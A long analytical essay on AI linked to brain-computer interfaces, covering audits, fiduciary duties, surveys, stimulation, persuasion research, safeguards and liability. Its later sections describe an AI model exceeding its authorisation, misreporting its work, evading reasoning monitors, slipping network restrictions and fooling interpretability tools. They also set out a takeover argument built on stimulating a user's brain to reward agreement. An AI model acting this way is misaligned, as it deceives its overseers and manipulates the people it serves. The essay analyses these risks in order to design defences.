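*Declaration on the ethics of brain-computer interfaces and augment intelligence* (Kaushik, 2022) summarises recommendations by Yi Zeng, Kang Sun and Enmeng Lu. These would prohibit bias against people who use BCIs, and would also prohibit users from using a BCI as an excuse to avoid their own responsibilities. Without the second rule, the official could keep the promises that turned out well and blame the AI for the rest.

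A record of what the AI contributed would make that excuse harder to use. For each offer, it could show whether she composed, selected or approved the words, and when she confirmed them, but it would not show whose judgement the offer expressed. It would understate the thinking done by someone who rejects three drafts for good reasons and accepts the fourth, and overstate it for someone who always accepts the first.

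Such a record is also sensitive. If it includes the drafts she rejected, it may reveal that she nearly offered £95. She can keep it as a sealed record. Her software combines each entry with a long random number, computes a short code from the two and sends him only the code. He can't work back from the code to the entry. If they later disagree about an offer, she gives him that entry and its random number, and he recomputes the code to check that nobody has altered the entry since. The method can't detect an entry that was false when the software wrote it, so someone still has to inspect the software.

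He might also ask to deal with her while the link is off. Turning off the whole link would silence her, so she could turn off only the general AI and use a simple decoder to confirm each of the main terms. Doing this for ten minutes before signing a ten-year contract is a small burden, but requiring it for every conversation would exhaust her, and no one would demand the same of a colleague who can speak. If the AI also stimulates her brain, her confirmation may be weaker evidence than it seems, because the effects of the stimulation could continue after the AI is off.

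Neither of them can check the AI, so both would benefit from an independent audit. An auditor could run the same simulated negotiation several hundred times, naming a company connected to the developer as the bidder in half the runs and an unconnected company in the other half. If the connected company gets a higher price on average, the AI is favouring it. This test needs no brain recordings. The AI might recognise the test, so the auditor should also compare completed real negotiations, with people's names removed.

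An audit is of little use to outsiders if the provider can suppress it. Nolan (2026) argues in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that AI laboratories alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. An auditor's contract should therefore include the right to publish serious findings without the provider's permission.

### OpenAI, Merge Labs and Sam Altman

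The official herself may know less about outside interests than about any other item on the negotiator's list. The best-documented example of such a conflict of interest involves OpenAI and Merge Labs, but Merge Labs has no users yet, so nobody can say that the conflict has harmed one.

In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that Altman, a co-founder of Merge Labs, would not invest his own money in the company, which hoped for a valuation of $850 million (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs*, 2026). OpenAI invested five months later. It did not disclose the amount (Padmanabhan, *OpenAI backs Sam Altman’s brain-computer interface startup Merge Labs*, 2026), but an unnamed source quoted by the technology site Dataconomy said that OpenAI made the largest investment in the round.

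OpenAI's money and AI models can therefore raise the value of a company that its chief executive helped to found. Merge Labs could in turn bring customers to OpenAI, which expects BCIs to let anyone "seamlessly interact with AI". This doesn't show that the investment was bad or that anyone acted improperly, and an investor that also supplies the AI has a good reason to want the link to work. But a prospective user should ask whether Altman holds founder's shares in Merge Labs and whether he stayed out of OpenAI's decision to invest.

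Those questions are reasonable because similar ones have come up before. Altman proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in Helion, a nuclear fusion company in which he has held shares since 2014, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman's outside bets raise fresh conflict questions as OpenAI nears IPO* (2026). The deal would have valued Helion at around $35 billion, more than six times its previous valuation. Altman took no part in the formal decision, but some employees were still uneasy that he had pressed for the investment. OpenAI's board had tightened its conflict-of-interest rules after briefly dismissing him in 2023 but never published the details. Mint's *Sam Altman’s side hustles blur the line* adds that because Altman holds no direct stake in OpenAI, his finances are harder to follow than those of executives whose wealth is in the company they run.

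In May 2026 a committee of the US House of Representatives asked OpenAI for documents about possible conflicts of interest, and the attorneys general of six states called for a review by the financial regulator. Hindustan Times' *Sam Altman’s Business Dealings Under GOP Scrutiny Ahead of OpenAI’s IPO* also reports that Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, testified that Altman had been "forthright" about his other companies. The critics were Republican politicians, and Taylor was testifying in a lawsuit brought by Musk, a competitor. Musk has a comparable double role, with Neuralink and the company that makes Grok.

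Stepping out of a board decision removes a conflict of interest from one investment, but not from the thousands of small recommendations that an AI makes afterwards. For example, the head of the company behind the official's AI might own part of the power company. If the AI led the official to accept £91 instead of £90, the city would pay an extra £1 million over ten years, and she would probably notice nothing odd. The AI might do this without being told to if its training had rewarded it for deals with the developer's partners. If the provider published its owners' interests, the city could at least use another AI for that contract.

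### Fiduciary AI

Lawyers and doctors also have knowledge that their clients can't check, so the law makes them fiduciaries, who must put a client's interests before their own. Bhattacharjee, Pilkington and Farahany (2025) propose the same for AI models trained on brain data. They argue that BCI users need this protection even more than patients do. A user can't see how the software has interpreted her signals, and the software may act within milliseconds. It may also use signals she isn't aware of producing.

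They adapt three traditional duties.

| Duty | What it would require | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | Never put profit or other people's interests before the user's, and disclose conflicts | The owners' interests; whether advice changes when the provider has a stake |
| Care | Design, test and monitor the system competently, and support the user's own decisions | Test results, error records and repairs |
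| Confidentiality | Expose as little brain data as possible, and share it only with informed consent | What data leaves the device, and who receives it |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues would build these duties in by using two models. The main model decodes brain signals and proposes actions. A separate guardian model checks each proposed action or data transfer against written fiduciary rules, and blocks or redirects anything that breaks them. For example, if an advertiser asked for a user's EEG patterns, the guardian model should block the request.

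Ethicists, doctors and lawyers would train the guardian by rating its decisions in simulated cases. It would also infer principles from how human professionals handle confidential information. Testers would then try to trick it, and engineers would use the successful attacks to improve it. Mathematical methods might prove that the software can't break a few critical rules, such as a ban on sharing raw recordings. The hardware would need protection too, because a chip from an untrustworthy supplier could copy brain data or alter the results.

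In an example from Bhattacharjee and colleagues, a decoder detects that a paralysed person is preparing to reach before the person is aware of it, as Nancy Smith's implant may have done when she played the piano. The guardian would let the robotic arm get ready but not move until the person consciously intended to reach. It would also watch for electrodes that fail with age, because the model could fill in the missing signals so smoothly that the arm kept working while its movements reflected the person's intentions less and less.

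A guardian can also be too protective, for example by refusing to send data to a researcher the user has chosen to trust. Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose that it warn the user, suggest a less risky option, ask whether she understands, and then let her decide. This is sensible, though a user who speaks slowly through an implant may find repeated warnings nearly as obstructive as a refusal.

All of this depends on whether a duty can bind a system whose goals nobody can verify. Bhattacharjee and colleagues concede that a model can learn to satisfy its raters during training while pursuing a different goal once deployed, and that even a slightly wrong objective can lead it to break its duty. The guardian has the same weakness as the main model. Suppose one in every 1,000 actions the main model proposes is disloyal, and the guardian misses 10% of those. If the two models fail independently,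 one in every 10,000 proposed actions will be disloyal and get through. But if the main model has learned in training which actions the guardian lets through, nearly all of its disloyal actions might get through. Two models from one company, trained on similar data, are unlikely to fail independently.

This objection is serious but doesn't defeat the proposal, because courts and regulators can't read a lawyer's mind either. They restrict what lawyers may do, require them to declare conflicts and punish them when they are caught. None of this works on an AI, which has no licence to lose, so the duty has to bind the company that provides it. The company doesn't need to know the AI's goals to limit what it can do. For example, a device that physically can't transmit raw recordings keeps them confidential. This makes confidentiality the easiest of the three duties to enforce. Loyalty is the hardest,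 because a disloyal recommendation can look just like an honest one.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues accept that technical safeguards are not enough and also want outside review boards, binding law and changes to companies. They suggest that BCI firms become public benefit corporations, whose charters let them weigh other goals against profit. OpenAI already has this form, and questions about Altman remain. A stronger suggestion is to give the neural data to a separate trust that owes its duties to users, so that the company needs the trust's agreement to use the data.

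Even an AI that was perfectly loyal to the official would solve only part of the power company's problem. The company's negotiator could be more confident that the official's offers were her own and that the AI's developer wasn't steering her. But the AI would owe the negotiator nothing, and it might help the official mislead him about what the city could pay. Lawyers have duties to the court as well as to their clients, and may not knowingly present false evidence. A fiduciary AI would need a similar limit before anyone except its user had much reason to trust it.

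### What surveys have asked the public

The most detailed survey is Pew Research Center's *AI and Human Enhancement*, which covered computer chip implants that would let people "more quickly and accurately process information". Pew questioned 10,260 US adults from 1 to 7 November 2021, before ChatGPT was released and before Neuralink had implanted its device in anyone.

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
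| Would widespread use be good or bad for society? | 13% good, 56% bad, 31% not sure |
| Would you want one yourself? | 20% yes, 78% no |
| Would such chips improve people's decisions? | 24% better, 31% worse, 42% about the same |
| Do you favour implants that help paralysed people move? | 77% favour, 8% oppose |
| Do you favour implants that turn thoughts into text? | 32% favour, 34% oppose |
| Do you favour implants that search the internet by thought? | 25% favour, 42% oppose |

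Searching by thought is the closest of these three uses to a link with a general AI, and it was the least popular. People evidently care more about what an implant is for than about the electrode itself. This should encourage developers of medical devices, but the public's goodwill toward those devices may not extend to a product for healthy people.

In a Pew survey, 59% of Americans said an off switch would make widespread use of brain implants more acceptable to them. That figure could include people who still oppose implants, only slightly less strongly. News reports can make the public sound keener than it is. Vanian (2022), in *Most people say they’re cool with having chips implanted in their brains*, wrote that six in ten Americans would consider an implant if they could turn it off. The Pew result does suggest that control matters to people, as does the finding that 65% wanted people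 with implants to play a major role in setting standards, compared with 46% for the companies and 44% for federal agencies.

People outside the United States are also reluctant to get brain chips. YouGov's *Computer chip technology* surveyed between 500 and 2,002 adults in each of 17 markets, and 20% of respondents said they would consider one. In Germany, 77% ruled it out, as did 65% in Hong Kong and Singapore, the most reluctant of the Asian markets.

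Posts on the social network X are more positive. *Public Perception of the Brain-Computer Interface*, which covers a decade of them, found that anticipation and trust were the most common emotions, followed by fear. But people who post about BCIs are not typical of the public, and the paper links their trust to the well-known universities behind trials such as BrainGate, so a company could not count on the same trust. First reactions may also change. *Factors influencing the social acceptance of brain-computer interface technology*, a study of the Chinese public, notes that people in long interviews often begin by accepting BCIs and end by rejecting them.

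Someone willing to have an implant may not be willing to believe a person who has one. A researcher could measure this trust by showing people the same promise from the same official, labelled either "speaks through an implant" or "an AI drafted this offer". Comparing the responses would show how much of the distrust is directed at the disability and how much at the AI.

### Inequality, authoritarian rule and cooperation

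In Pew's survey, 57% expected widespread use of brain chips to widen the gap between richer and poorer Americans, and 10% expected it to narrow the gap. Zeng, Sun and Lu share the majority's concern, and Quartz warns of a new "super-class". They have reason to worry, because the same percentage raise is worth more to someone who earns more. If a link costs £100,000 and raises its user's pay by 10%, someone who earns £200,000 recovers the cost in five years and can then buy a better link, while someone who earns £20,000 needs fifty years to recover it.

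Quartz also mentions an opposite effect. Lawyers and doctors earn more partly because few people have their knowledge, so their pay might fall if anyone could acquire it through a link. Both predictions assume that a link would make healthy people much more capable than a good AI on a screen would, which is doubtful because human thinking speed is limited. Unequal access to the AI may therefore matter more than unequal access to surgery. The inequality is more immediate for disabled people, because a speech BCI that only rich patients can afford leaves the others unable to speak.

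Links could also give governments a new kind of power over people. No government is known to use them this way, and a machine that reads political opinions is still speculative, because decoders produce mostly gibberish from free thought. But a ruler might not need an accurate machine. Suppose a government screens 100,000 civil servants, of whom 1,000 are disloyal, with a test that catches 90% of the disloyal and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. It will flag 10,800 people, and eleven out of twelve of them will be loyal. The test would be hopeless for finding opponents, but it might work quite well for frightening all 100,000 into obedience.

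Write access would be more dangerous, and it could spread without anyone ordering it. An implant might begin as a treatment for depression, then become popular with healthy people who want more energy, and eventually be adjusted by employers or ministries to make staff more committed. Each step would look like a small extension of the last, and the people affected might feel happier throughout. Six in ten of Pew's respondents thought most people would feel pressure to get an implant if use became widespread.

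A provider could have political influence without changing any one person much. In an electorate of a million people where 200,000 have links, an AI that led 3% of linked voters to switch to the same candidate would move 6,000 votes and change the margin by 12,000. Each of those voters could give sincere reasons for the choice. Auditors could detect the effect only by comparing large numbers of linked and unlinked voters. This is a reason to have several competing providers as well as good auditors.

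Some people hope, however, that links could help people understand one another. Quartz has speculated about an age of telepathy, but so far there is only BrainNet, in which people sent each other one bit at a time. Even communication far short of telepathy could be valuable. For example, suppose the city would pay up to £95 and the power company would accept £88. The official insists that she can't go above £85, the negotiator insists on £97, and they give up, although any price between £88 and £95 would have suited both. A neutral program could compare their true limits in secret and reveal only that a deal is possible.

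That program needs no implant, but both sides could lie to it. A link would improve on it if it could show that a person was telling the truth about their limit, but no present device can do this reliably. If one ever could, honest people would gain by using it. So many of them might then agree to it that anyone who refused in order to keep their thoughts private would look like a liar.

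## Limiting what the AI can do to the brain

If an AI could stimulate a linked negotiator's brain, both she and the other side would have to ask whether the stimulation had changed her mind. How much they should worry depends on what stimulation can do, and most of what doctors know about that comes from treating Parkinson's disease.

### Stimulators that adjust themselves

Conventional deep brain stimulation (DBS) sends a steady current through electrodes deep in the brain, whether the patient is stiff, moving well or asleep. An adaptive stimulator is a closed-loop device, like some epilepsy implants. It adjusts the current in response to the activity around its electrodes. Most of these devices track beta waves, a rhythm of 13 to 30 cycles per second that is stronger when someone with Parkinson's is slow and stiff.

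*Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease* (Koeglsperger, Scherer and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of controller. Both work more like a thermostat than a general AI. The fast kind has one threshold and responds whenever a burst of beta waves crosses it. The slow kind has two thresholds and adjusts the current over several minutes to keep the waves between them.

The first large trial in patients' homes, ADAPT-PD, enrolled 68 people who already had conventional DBS. It measured how many hours a day they moved well without troublesome involuntary movements. Patients passed the main test as long as they didn't lose much of this time compared with conventional stimulation, and 91% passed with the slow controller and 79% with the fast one. The average gain was about 1.4 hours a day, but results varied widely. With the slow controller, 22 patients did better than before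 and 13 did worse. With the fast one, 13 did better and 16 did worse. Adaptive control is a smaller improvement on a treatment that already works, since getting a stimulator often adds three to five hours.

According to *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank*, patients also knew when they were on conventional stimulation, so their expectations may explain part of the gain. The same is true of *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson’s disease*, in which eight patients reported better overall well-being on an adaptive stimulator and six chose to keep it.

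In ADAPT-PD, 44 of the 45 people who entered the long-term phase stayed on adaptive stimulation, though their quality-of-life scores didn't change. About 45% of patients preferred an adaptive mode even though it gave them fewer good hours. Koeglsperger and colleagues suggest that these patients may have valued steadier days or feeling more in control, which the main measure would not capture. That is plausible, but it also means that a patient's preference for a setting is incomplete evidence of what the setting does.

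In these devices, a heartbeat or a movement can contaminate the recording and make the controller stimulate, or stop stimulating, at the wrong time. Simple built-in protections limit the current, smooth the signal and enforce pauses between changes.

### Effects on mood and impulse control

Brain stimulation meant to treat movement problems sometimes changes how people feel and behave. *Elevated Mood Induced by Subthalamic Nucleus Deep Brain Stimulation* describes a 73-year-old man whose mood rose when the current reached one part of the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure that surgeons often target in Parkinson's disease. *Complications and Ethical Challenges in Neurosurgery for Psychiatric Disorders* lists more serious changes after deep brain stimulation, including talkative, impulsive episodes, gambling, excessive shopping and hypersexuality. Doctors can often manage these by adjusting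 the current.

The direction of the change is hard to predict. *Psychiatric disorders after deep brain stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus* (Lellis, Herbas and da Silva, 2024) reviewed 11 studies and found that depression was the most frequent disorder. Only two of the studies reported mania by itself.

Some problems come from medication rather than stimulation. *Local Field Potential Biomarkers of Non‐Motor Symptoms in Parkinson's Disease* attributes problems with impulse control to the dopamine drugs that most of these patients take. The risk rises just after surgery, because a patient with a stimulator needs less of the drug and may have too much dopamine until doctors lower the dose. Another study, *In Parkinson’s disease dopaminergic medication and deep brain stimulation*, tested 20 patients with the drugs and the stimulation each on and off. The two together made patients more likely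 to act too quickly, but didn't affect how they weighed evidence before a decision or chose between a small reward now and a larger one later.

These effects fall far short of inserting a belief or a plan. An electrode acts on the neurons near it, whatever each of them is doing. A belief such as "my sister is lying to me" presumably depends on a pattern spread over a great many neurons, and the pattern probably differs from person to person. Nobody knows how to find that pattern, and no known device could write it.

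It is also hard for a stimulator to detect whether it has changed a patient's mood. According to Koeglsperger and colleagues, beta waves account for only 17 to 20% of the variation between patients in the severity of movement symptoms, and they are weakly and inconsistently related to mood. *Superintelligence, Superintimate*, an essay on the website of MIT's college of computing, therefore overstates the case in claiming that there are no practical obstacles to going from stabilising a patient's mood to "nudging" it. But doctors have already changed people's moods and impulses by accident, and someone could try to do it on purpose.

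### The takeover argument

Write access would make it easier for a misaligned AI to take control of a person, niplav argues. The argument needs five premises:

1. The AI pursues a goal that the person would oppose.
2. It can choose how the device stimulates her brain.
3. Some stimulation within the device's range would make her do what the goal requires.
4. The AI can find that stimulation.
5. Nobody notices and stops it in time.

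If all five hold, the AI gains the use of her hands, her bank account and her keys. She might, in niplav's example, help it run copies of itself on more powerful computers. Limiting the AI to a few bits and one region of the brain might not prevent this, in niplav's view, because the brain isn't made of separate modules and a small intervention could have wide effects. People also have no practice in resisting manipulation of their neurons, though they have had a great deal with manipulative speech.

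An obvious objection is that the third premise is false of present devices. A current that makes a person euphoric doesn't make them take a specific action, such as copying a file. The brain's lack of separate modules creates a risk, but it also makes stimulation hard to aim, because a pulse can have wide effects.

The fourth premise is less reassuring. If a stimulator has 4,000 possible settings and each takes ten minutes to try, an AI could try them all in 28 days. None is likely to produce a plan, but some might reliably lift her mood.

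A stimulator too coarse to insert a belief could still influence a person's decisions by lifting her mood. The AI could make its proposals in ordinary words and use the stimulator only to reward her for accepting them. If she felt slightly better after every "yes", she might come to say "yes" more often and believe that she simply liked the proposals. The AI would need only one bit of write access, to turn the stimulation on or off, and no knowledge of how the brain stores beliefs. No known study has shown that this works in people, and it would fail if her mood changed too slowly for her brain to connect the change with the choice.

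Someone could check for this in the stimulator's records. If the current normally rises in 30% of five-minute periods, it should rise by chance within five minutes of about 30 of her next 100 approvals. A rise after 50 of them would happen by chance less than once in 10,000 times. The cause might still be innocent. She might make most of her decisions when she is up and moving, for example, so the checker should compare approvals with refusals she made in similar circumstances.

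### What an AI can learn by reading

A link that only reads from the brain makes the second premise false. niplav accepts that this kind of takeover would then not be a concern, but adds that the AI could still learn about human psychology faster.

An ordinary chatbot learns from a person's replies what persuades her. A brain link might also show the AI how she reacted to each sentence, including sentences she ignored. She can't easily withhold those reactions the way she can decline to answer a question.

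Suppose an AI has two ways of putting a request to her, and she agrees 50% of the time with one and 60% with the other. Using only her yes-or-no answers, the AI would need about 770 requests to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If her brain activity also gave a graded measure of how appealing she finds each request, and the two versions differed on it by half a standard deviation, about 126 requests would be enough. The half standard deviation is a guess, because nobody has shown that an implant can provide such a measure.

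The AI can then use what it has learned without access to her neurons, by talking to her. It could also manipulate someone who is checking it. niplav describes an AI that understands the tools people use to inspect its internal workings, and changes itself so that those tools show something designed to move the inspector, such as signs that it is suffering because people confine it.

### Experiments on AI persuasion

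Nobody has tested AI persuasion through a brain link. Recent experiments used typed conversation, which any linked person could also have with her AI.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how well AI and increasingly skilled people persuaded others in 18,978 conversations. In the first study, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions on a scale from 0 to 100. They rated it again after chatting for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI that argued for the position. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with the change among people who had chatted with an AI about something neutral.

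| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | The AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from a tournament of 1,154 people | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had helped choose the topics, spent about eight hours preparing and could win up to £1,000. In a second study, they were coached by practising against the AI that had beaten them and seeing what it would have written in their place, but the AI still won. Among people who began by opposing a position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to a person.

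The AI's main advantage seems to have been how much it could write. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human reply length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

An earlier set of experiments is consistent with this. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that each additional piece of information in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. At that rate, the debaters' original deficit of 4.6 points corresponds to about 15 pieces of information. The comparison is rough because the two projects may have counted information differently.

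The 2025 experiments also tested whether models are more persuasive when they have information about the person. The researchers gave some models the participant's starting opinion and the reasons for it, and trained others on personal details such as age and political party as well. This made the models more persuasive, but the gain was small compared with using larger models or training them to persuade. So brain data might add less to an AI's influence than one would expect. However, personal details are a poor substitute for a person's reaction to each sentence as it arrives, which neither project measured.

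Changing someone's opinion of a policy is also easier than getting her to make a sacrifice. But in the last study by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants could give real money to Save the Children, and the AI was more than three times as effective at raising donations as professional canvassers. This isn't necessarily manipulation, since people may have given because they heard good reasons, but an AI this persuasive could also persuade people for a bad purpose.

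### GPT-6.1 Astra and its successor

An AI would satisfy the first premise of the takeover argument if it put finishing a task ahead of the limits it was given, even if it weren't hostile. Developers have already found their own models putting tasks ahead of limits in this way.

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model tended to exceed its authorisation without checking back, and sometimes misreported what it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that it sometimes used outside tools or services even when that could be unsafe.

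The model had also become better at finishing difficult tasks instead of giving up early. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping an agent within its permitted scope and letting it push through obstacles. This trade-off matters to a linked person because her hesitation could be one of the obstacles. A persistent agent tasked with getting her to take her medicine might treat "not now" as a problem to solve.

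OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had recently resumed training its most capable models, after a pause prompted by a series of security incidents, and had cut off the models' internet access. According to OpenAI's safety document, quoted in thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model did about as well on most alignment tests as GPT-6 Astra, the version before the scrapped one, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. In some tests it was also better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning.

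None of these tests involved a brain. They show that a developer can find a fault and hold a model back, which counts in OpenAI's favour. But releasing a successor doesn't prove that the fault is gone, and a model that leaves things out of its reports is unreliable on whether it has stayed within its limits. A link therefore needs limits that hold even when the AI behaves badly.

### Safeguards compared

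Each of the safeguards below blocks some of the routes to harm and leaves others open.

| Safeguard | What it protects | What can still go wrong | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only link | The brain, from any stimulation | The AI learns from brain signals and persuades in words | No treatment or sense of touch through the link |
| Fixed limits on stimulation | The brain, from strong or sudden changes | Slow or well-timed changes within the limits | Less room to tailor treatment |
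| Processing on the device | Raw recordings and unspoken reactions | The AI still receives words and choices | A weaker decoder; less data for improving it |
| AI separate from the stimulator | Treatment, from the AI's goals and errors | The stimulator makes errors of its own | Two systems to maintain; treatment can't use what the AI knows |
| Stop that doesn't depend on the AI | The power to end stimulation | Harm before anyone uses it | Extra hardware; false alarms |
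| Safe state after disconnection | Health and speech when something fails | The fallback itself is out of date | Regular testing |

A read-only link gives the strongest protection against a takeover, provided the device has no circuit that can stimulate the brain. If software merely keeps such a circuit off, an update could turn it on. Someone who only wants to speak or move a cursor loses little with a read-only link, so a designer should have to justify adding write access.

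When people need stimulation, it should be kept within limits. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* proposes that regulators approve a range of voltages, frequencies and pulse lengths in advance, and that any attempt to leave the range should trigger a doctor's review. It also proposes keeping every earlier version of the software, so that if a controller that keeps learning drifts from its approved behaviour, a doctor can restore a version that worked.

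Keeping the current within a fixed range wouldn't by itself stop an AI from rewarding its user for saying "yes", because each small rise could stay within the range. If the current could change only slightly every few minutes, it would be harder for the AI to tie a reward to one particular choice. This speed limit might make treatment little worse for patients, since the slow controller in ADAPT-PD did better than the fast one. But it wouldn't prevent a gradual shift in mood over weeks, so someone also needs to compare the average current from month to month.

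With on-device processing, the implant or a small unit worn near it decodes the brain signals and sends out only the result, such as the words a person is trying to say. The AI then can't monitor her brain's reactions to its arguments. According to the essay, such a device is plausible by 2035. A general AI would probably still run on distant computers, so it would receive her words and could learn something from how long she took to answer.

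The essay also proposes restricting commercial decoders to the brain's movement areas unless the patient agrees to more, on the grounds that private thoughts lie elsewhere. But the BrainGate experiments on inner speech found traces of it in the motor cortex. The restriction would reduce what an AI could learn but wouldn't guarantee privacy.

Separating the AI from the stimulator keeps the treatment but makes the second premise of the takeover argument false. A simple controller with fixed rules runs the stimulator, and no wire or radio channel connects the AI to either. This is much safer than relying on a rule in the AI's instructions or a filter on a shared network. Digital Trends reports that one of OpenAI's agents got through a gap in the company's network restrictions during training.

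The drawback is that the stimulator can't use the AI's knowledge. Cora, the fictional patient whose implant might cheer her up at a funeral, would benefit from a stimulator that could read her calendar. But her pause button would solve most of that problem without giving the AI access to the stimulator.

The same measures protect against human intruders. The Council of the European Union's research paper *From vision to reality* (2024) warns that outsiders could intercept, steal or manipulate neural data, and the MIT essay notes that wireless connections and software updates could also give them access to the stimulation settings. Encryption and checks on the origin of each update help keep intruders out. If they get in, a limit built into the circuit still helps because it applies no matter who sends the command.

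Like a veto over the AI's actions, the stimulator's stop button should bypass the AI. It should act directly on the stimulator's circuit. Stimulation might make the user so content that she never wants to press the button, so a person she has chosen should have a second button.

The stop button should put the device into a safe state, which isn't always zero current, because losing stimulation suddenly can be dangerous. For someone with Parkinson's, the safe state is a steady current at a level their doctor has already tested, as in conventional DBS. A speech implant should fall back on its basic decoder. If every stop leads to a safe state, a false alarm does little harm, and people can press the button without being certain that something is wrong. The device should enter the same state automatically when it loses contact with its controller or receives signals that make no sense. The clinic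 should test the stop under supervision a few times a year, because a patient's needs change and the current that was safe last year may no longer suit her.

None of this hardware stops an AI from talking its user into something. Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment with a slowed AI offers the best available clue to a remedy. Software outside the AI could limit it to about 50 words every minute and a half whenever it argues for an important decision, such as a large payment or wider permissions for itself. In the experiment, this limit removed about 4 of the AI's 14 points of influence, so it would weaken persuasion without preventing it. It would also slow down honest explanations, so the user should be able to ask for the full version, preferably after writing down what she thinks.

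## Assigning responsibility and applying the law

Safeguards make accidents rarer, but a link that acts for its user every day will eventually lose money or hurt someone. The user, the companies and the clinic may then each plausibly blame the others.

### A wheelchair that starts by mistake

Suppose the woman who plans dinners with her agent also lets it drive her wheelchair. She stops outside a shop and looks at a café where she often has lunch. The decoder puts the odds that she wants to go there at 7 to 3. The agent combines this with its record of her habits, which favour the café by 5 to 1 at this time of day, and calculates a probability of 92%. The maker set the chair to move at 90% or above, so it sets off. She was only wondering whether the café was open. The chair hits a passer-by and breaks his ankle, which costs him £20,000 in treatment and lost wages.

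Three weeks earlier, the AI supplier had updated its model. The old version would have counted her habits at only 3 to 1, which gives 87.5%, and the chair would not have moved. The woman had also switched off a setting that made the chair ask before moving, because it was slow. The clinic had not recalibrated her decoder for four months, and the maker had not fitted a sensor to detect people in the way.

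| Party | What it could foresee | What it could control |
|---|---|---|
| User | That the chair sometimes starts when she doesn't want it to, if anyone told her | Whether it asks before moving, and where she uses it |
| Maker of the link | That the software would misread some intentions | The 90% threshold, the sensors, and whether to accept the new model |
| AI supplier | That an update could change how other companies' products behave, though perhaps not that one was a wheelchair | The model, its testing and the notice it gives of changes |
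| Clinic | That decoders become less accurate between calibrations | Calibration, training and advice on settings |

Each of the four had some chance to prevent the collision, but dividing the £20,000 among them is hard. The passer-by also has to prove what happened inside a system he has never seen.

### The responsibility gap

Some writers fear that BCIs will cause harm for which nobody can fairly be held responsible, because the user didn't intend it, the maker couldn't predict the particular movement that caused it, and software can't be punished. Shenderuk-Zhidkov and Hramov (2026), in *Large Language Models as a Semantic Interface and Ethical Mediator*, describe responsibility spreading along a chain of people until it is hard to assign to any of them. One of their examples is an experimental memory implant for Alzheimer's disease, which uses machine learning to recognise the brain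 activity that accompanies successful memorising and strengthens it with stimulation. The patient, the surgeon, the developer and the operator all have some part in what the implant does. Wolkenstein, Jox and Friedrich connect the problem to the algorithms inside BCIs, which make it harder to know what happened.

Bublitz, Wolkenstein and colleagues (2018), in *Legal Liabilities of Users of Brain-Computer Interfaces*, applied ordinary legal principles, mainly from European civil law, to typical accidents and found an answer in most cases. They accept that there is an "epistemic gap", because it can remain unclear whether the person or the BCI started a movement. But the user will usually still be responsible, even if a computer with self-learning software controlled the harmful event. Using a machine that could foreseeably behave in unforeseeable ways is enough for negligence or recklessness.

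On this view, the woman can't escape liability by proving that she never meant to move. *Understanding the Ethical Issues of Brain-Computer Interfaces (BCIs)*, a later review, distinguishes three ways Bublitz and colleagues think users can become liable: through what they do with the BCI, harm they fail to prevent, and the foreseeable results of using a BCI at all. The second would apply if she saw the man and had time to stop. The third might apply because she turned off the confirmation setting.

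Writers who hold users responsible often compare a BCI to a car or a dog, whose owner answers for what it does. According to Burwell and colleagues, most of the BCI researchers in one survey held this view, though others would treat an unintended action as a flaw in the device. A survey in Germany also found strong support for user responsibility. But *Understanding Technology, Changing the World* (2021), an editorial on that survey, points out that users themselves apparently tend to deny responsibility, at least for unsuccessful or harmful actions. This fits the evidence that users take success as a sign that they were in control. It also means that a user's own account after an accident is weak evidence, even if she is honest.

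The comparison with a car has limits. In *When Thinking is Doing*, Rainey, Maslen and Savulescu (2020) argue that the law should mostly treat BCI actions like any others, and should widen its traditional definition of an action as a "willed bodily movement" to include them. However, users have less control over a device through their brain activity than people have over their limbs, and they can foresee less of what it will do. The woman can't reliably keep herself from thinking about lunch, whereas a driver can keep her foot off the pedal.

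Fairness is also a problem. *Two Problems of Moral Luck for Brain-Computer Interfaces* warns that people who depend on BCIs may end up deserving more blame and punishment than others because of factors beyond their control. For example, idly thinking of stepping forward might start her chair, but it wouldn't move an able-bodied man. *Brain-Computer Interface tool use and the Contemplation Conundrum* would avoid this by making moral responsibility depend mainly on what the person intended, not on what happened. That seems right about blame. She did nothing wrong by looking at a café, although switching off the confirmation may have been careless. But her intention doesn't help settle compensation, because the passer-by's ankle injury costs the same whatever she intended.

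Intention is even harder to establish in children. *Use of Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces in Pediatric Neurosurgery* notes that their frontal lobes are still developing, so it may be difficult to tell whether a harmful act was intended or resulted from a decoding error.

Another proposal, by Schönau, is to scale the user's liability to how much control each type of BCI gives her. Someone who steers a cursor directly would bear most of the responsibility, and someone whose agent acts on an inferred goal would bear much less. This is a sensible starting point, but control also depends on the settings. The woman could have kept the confirmation on, while only the maker could change the 90% threshold.

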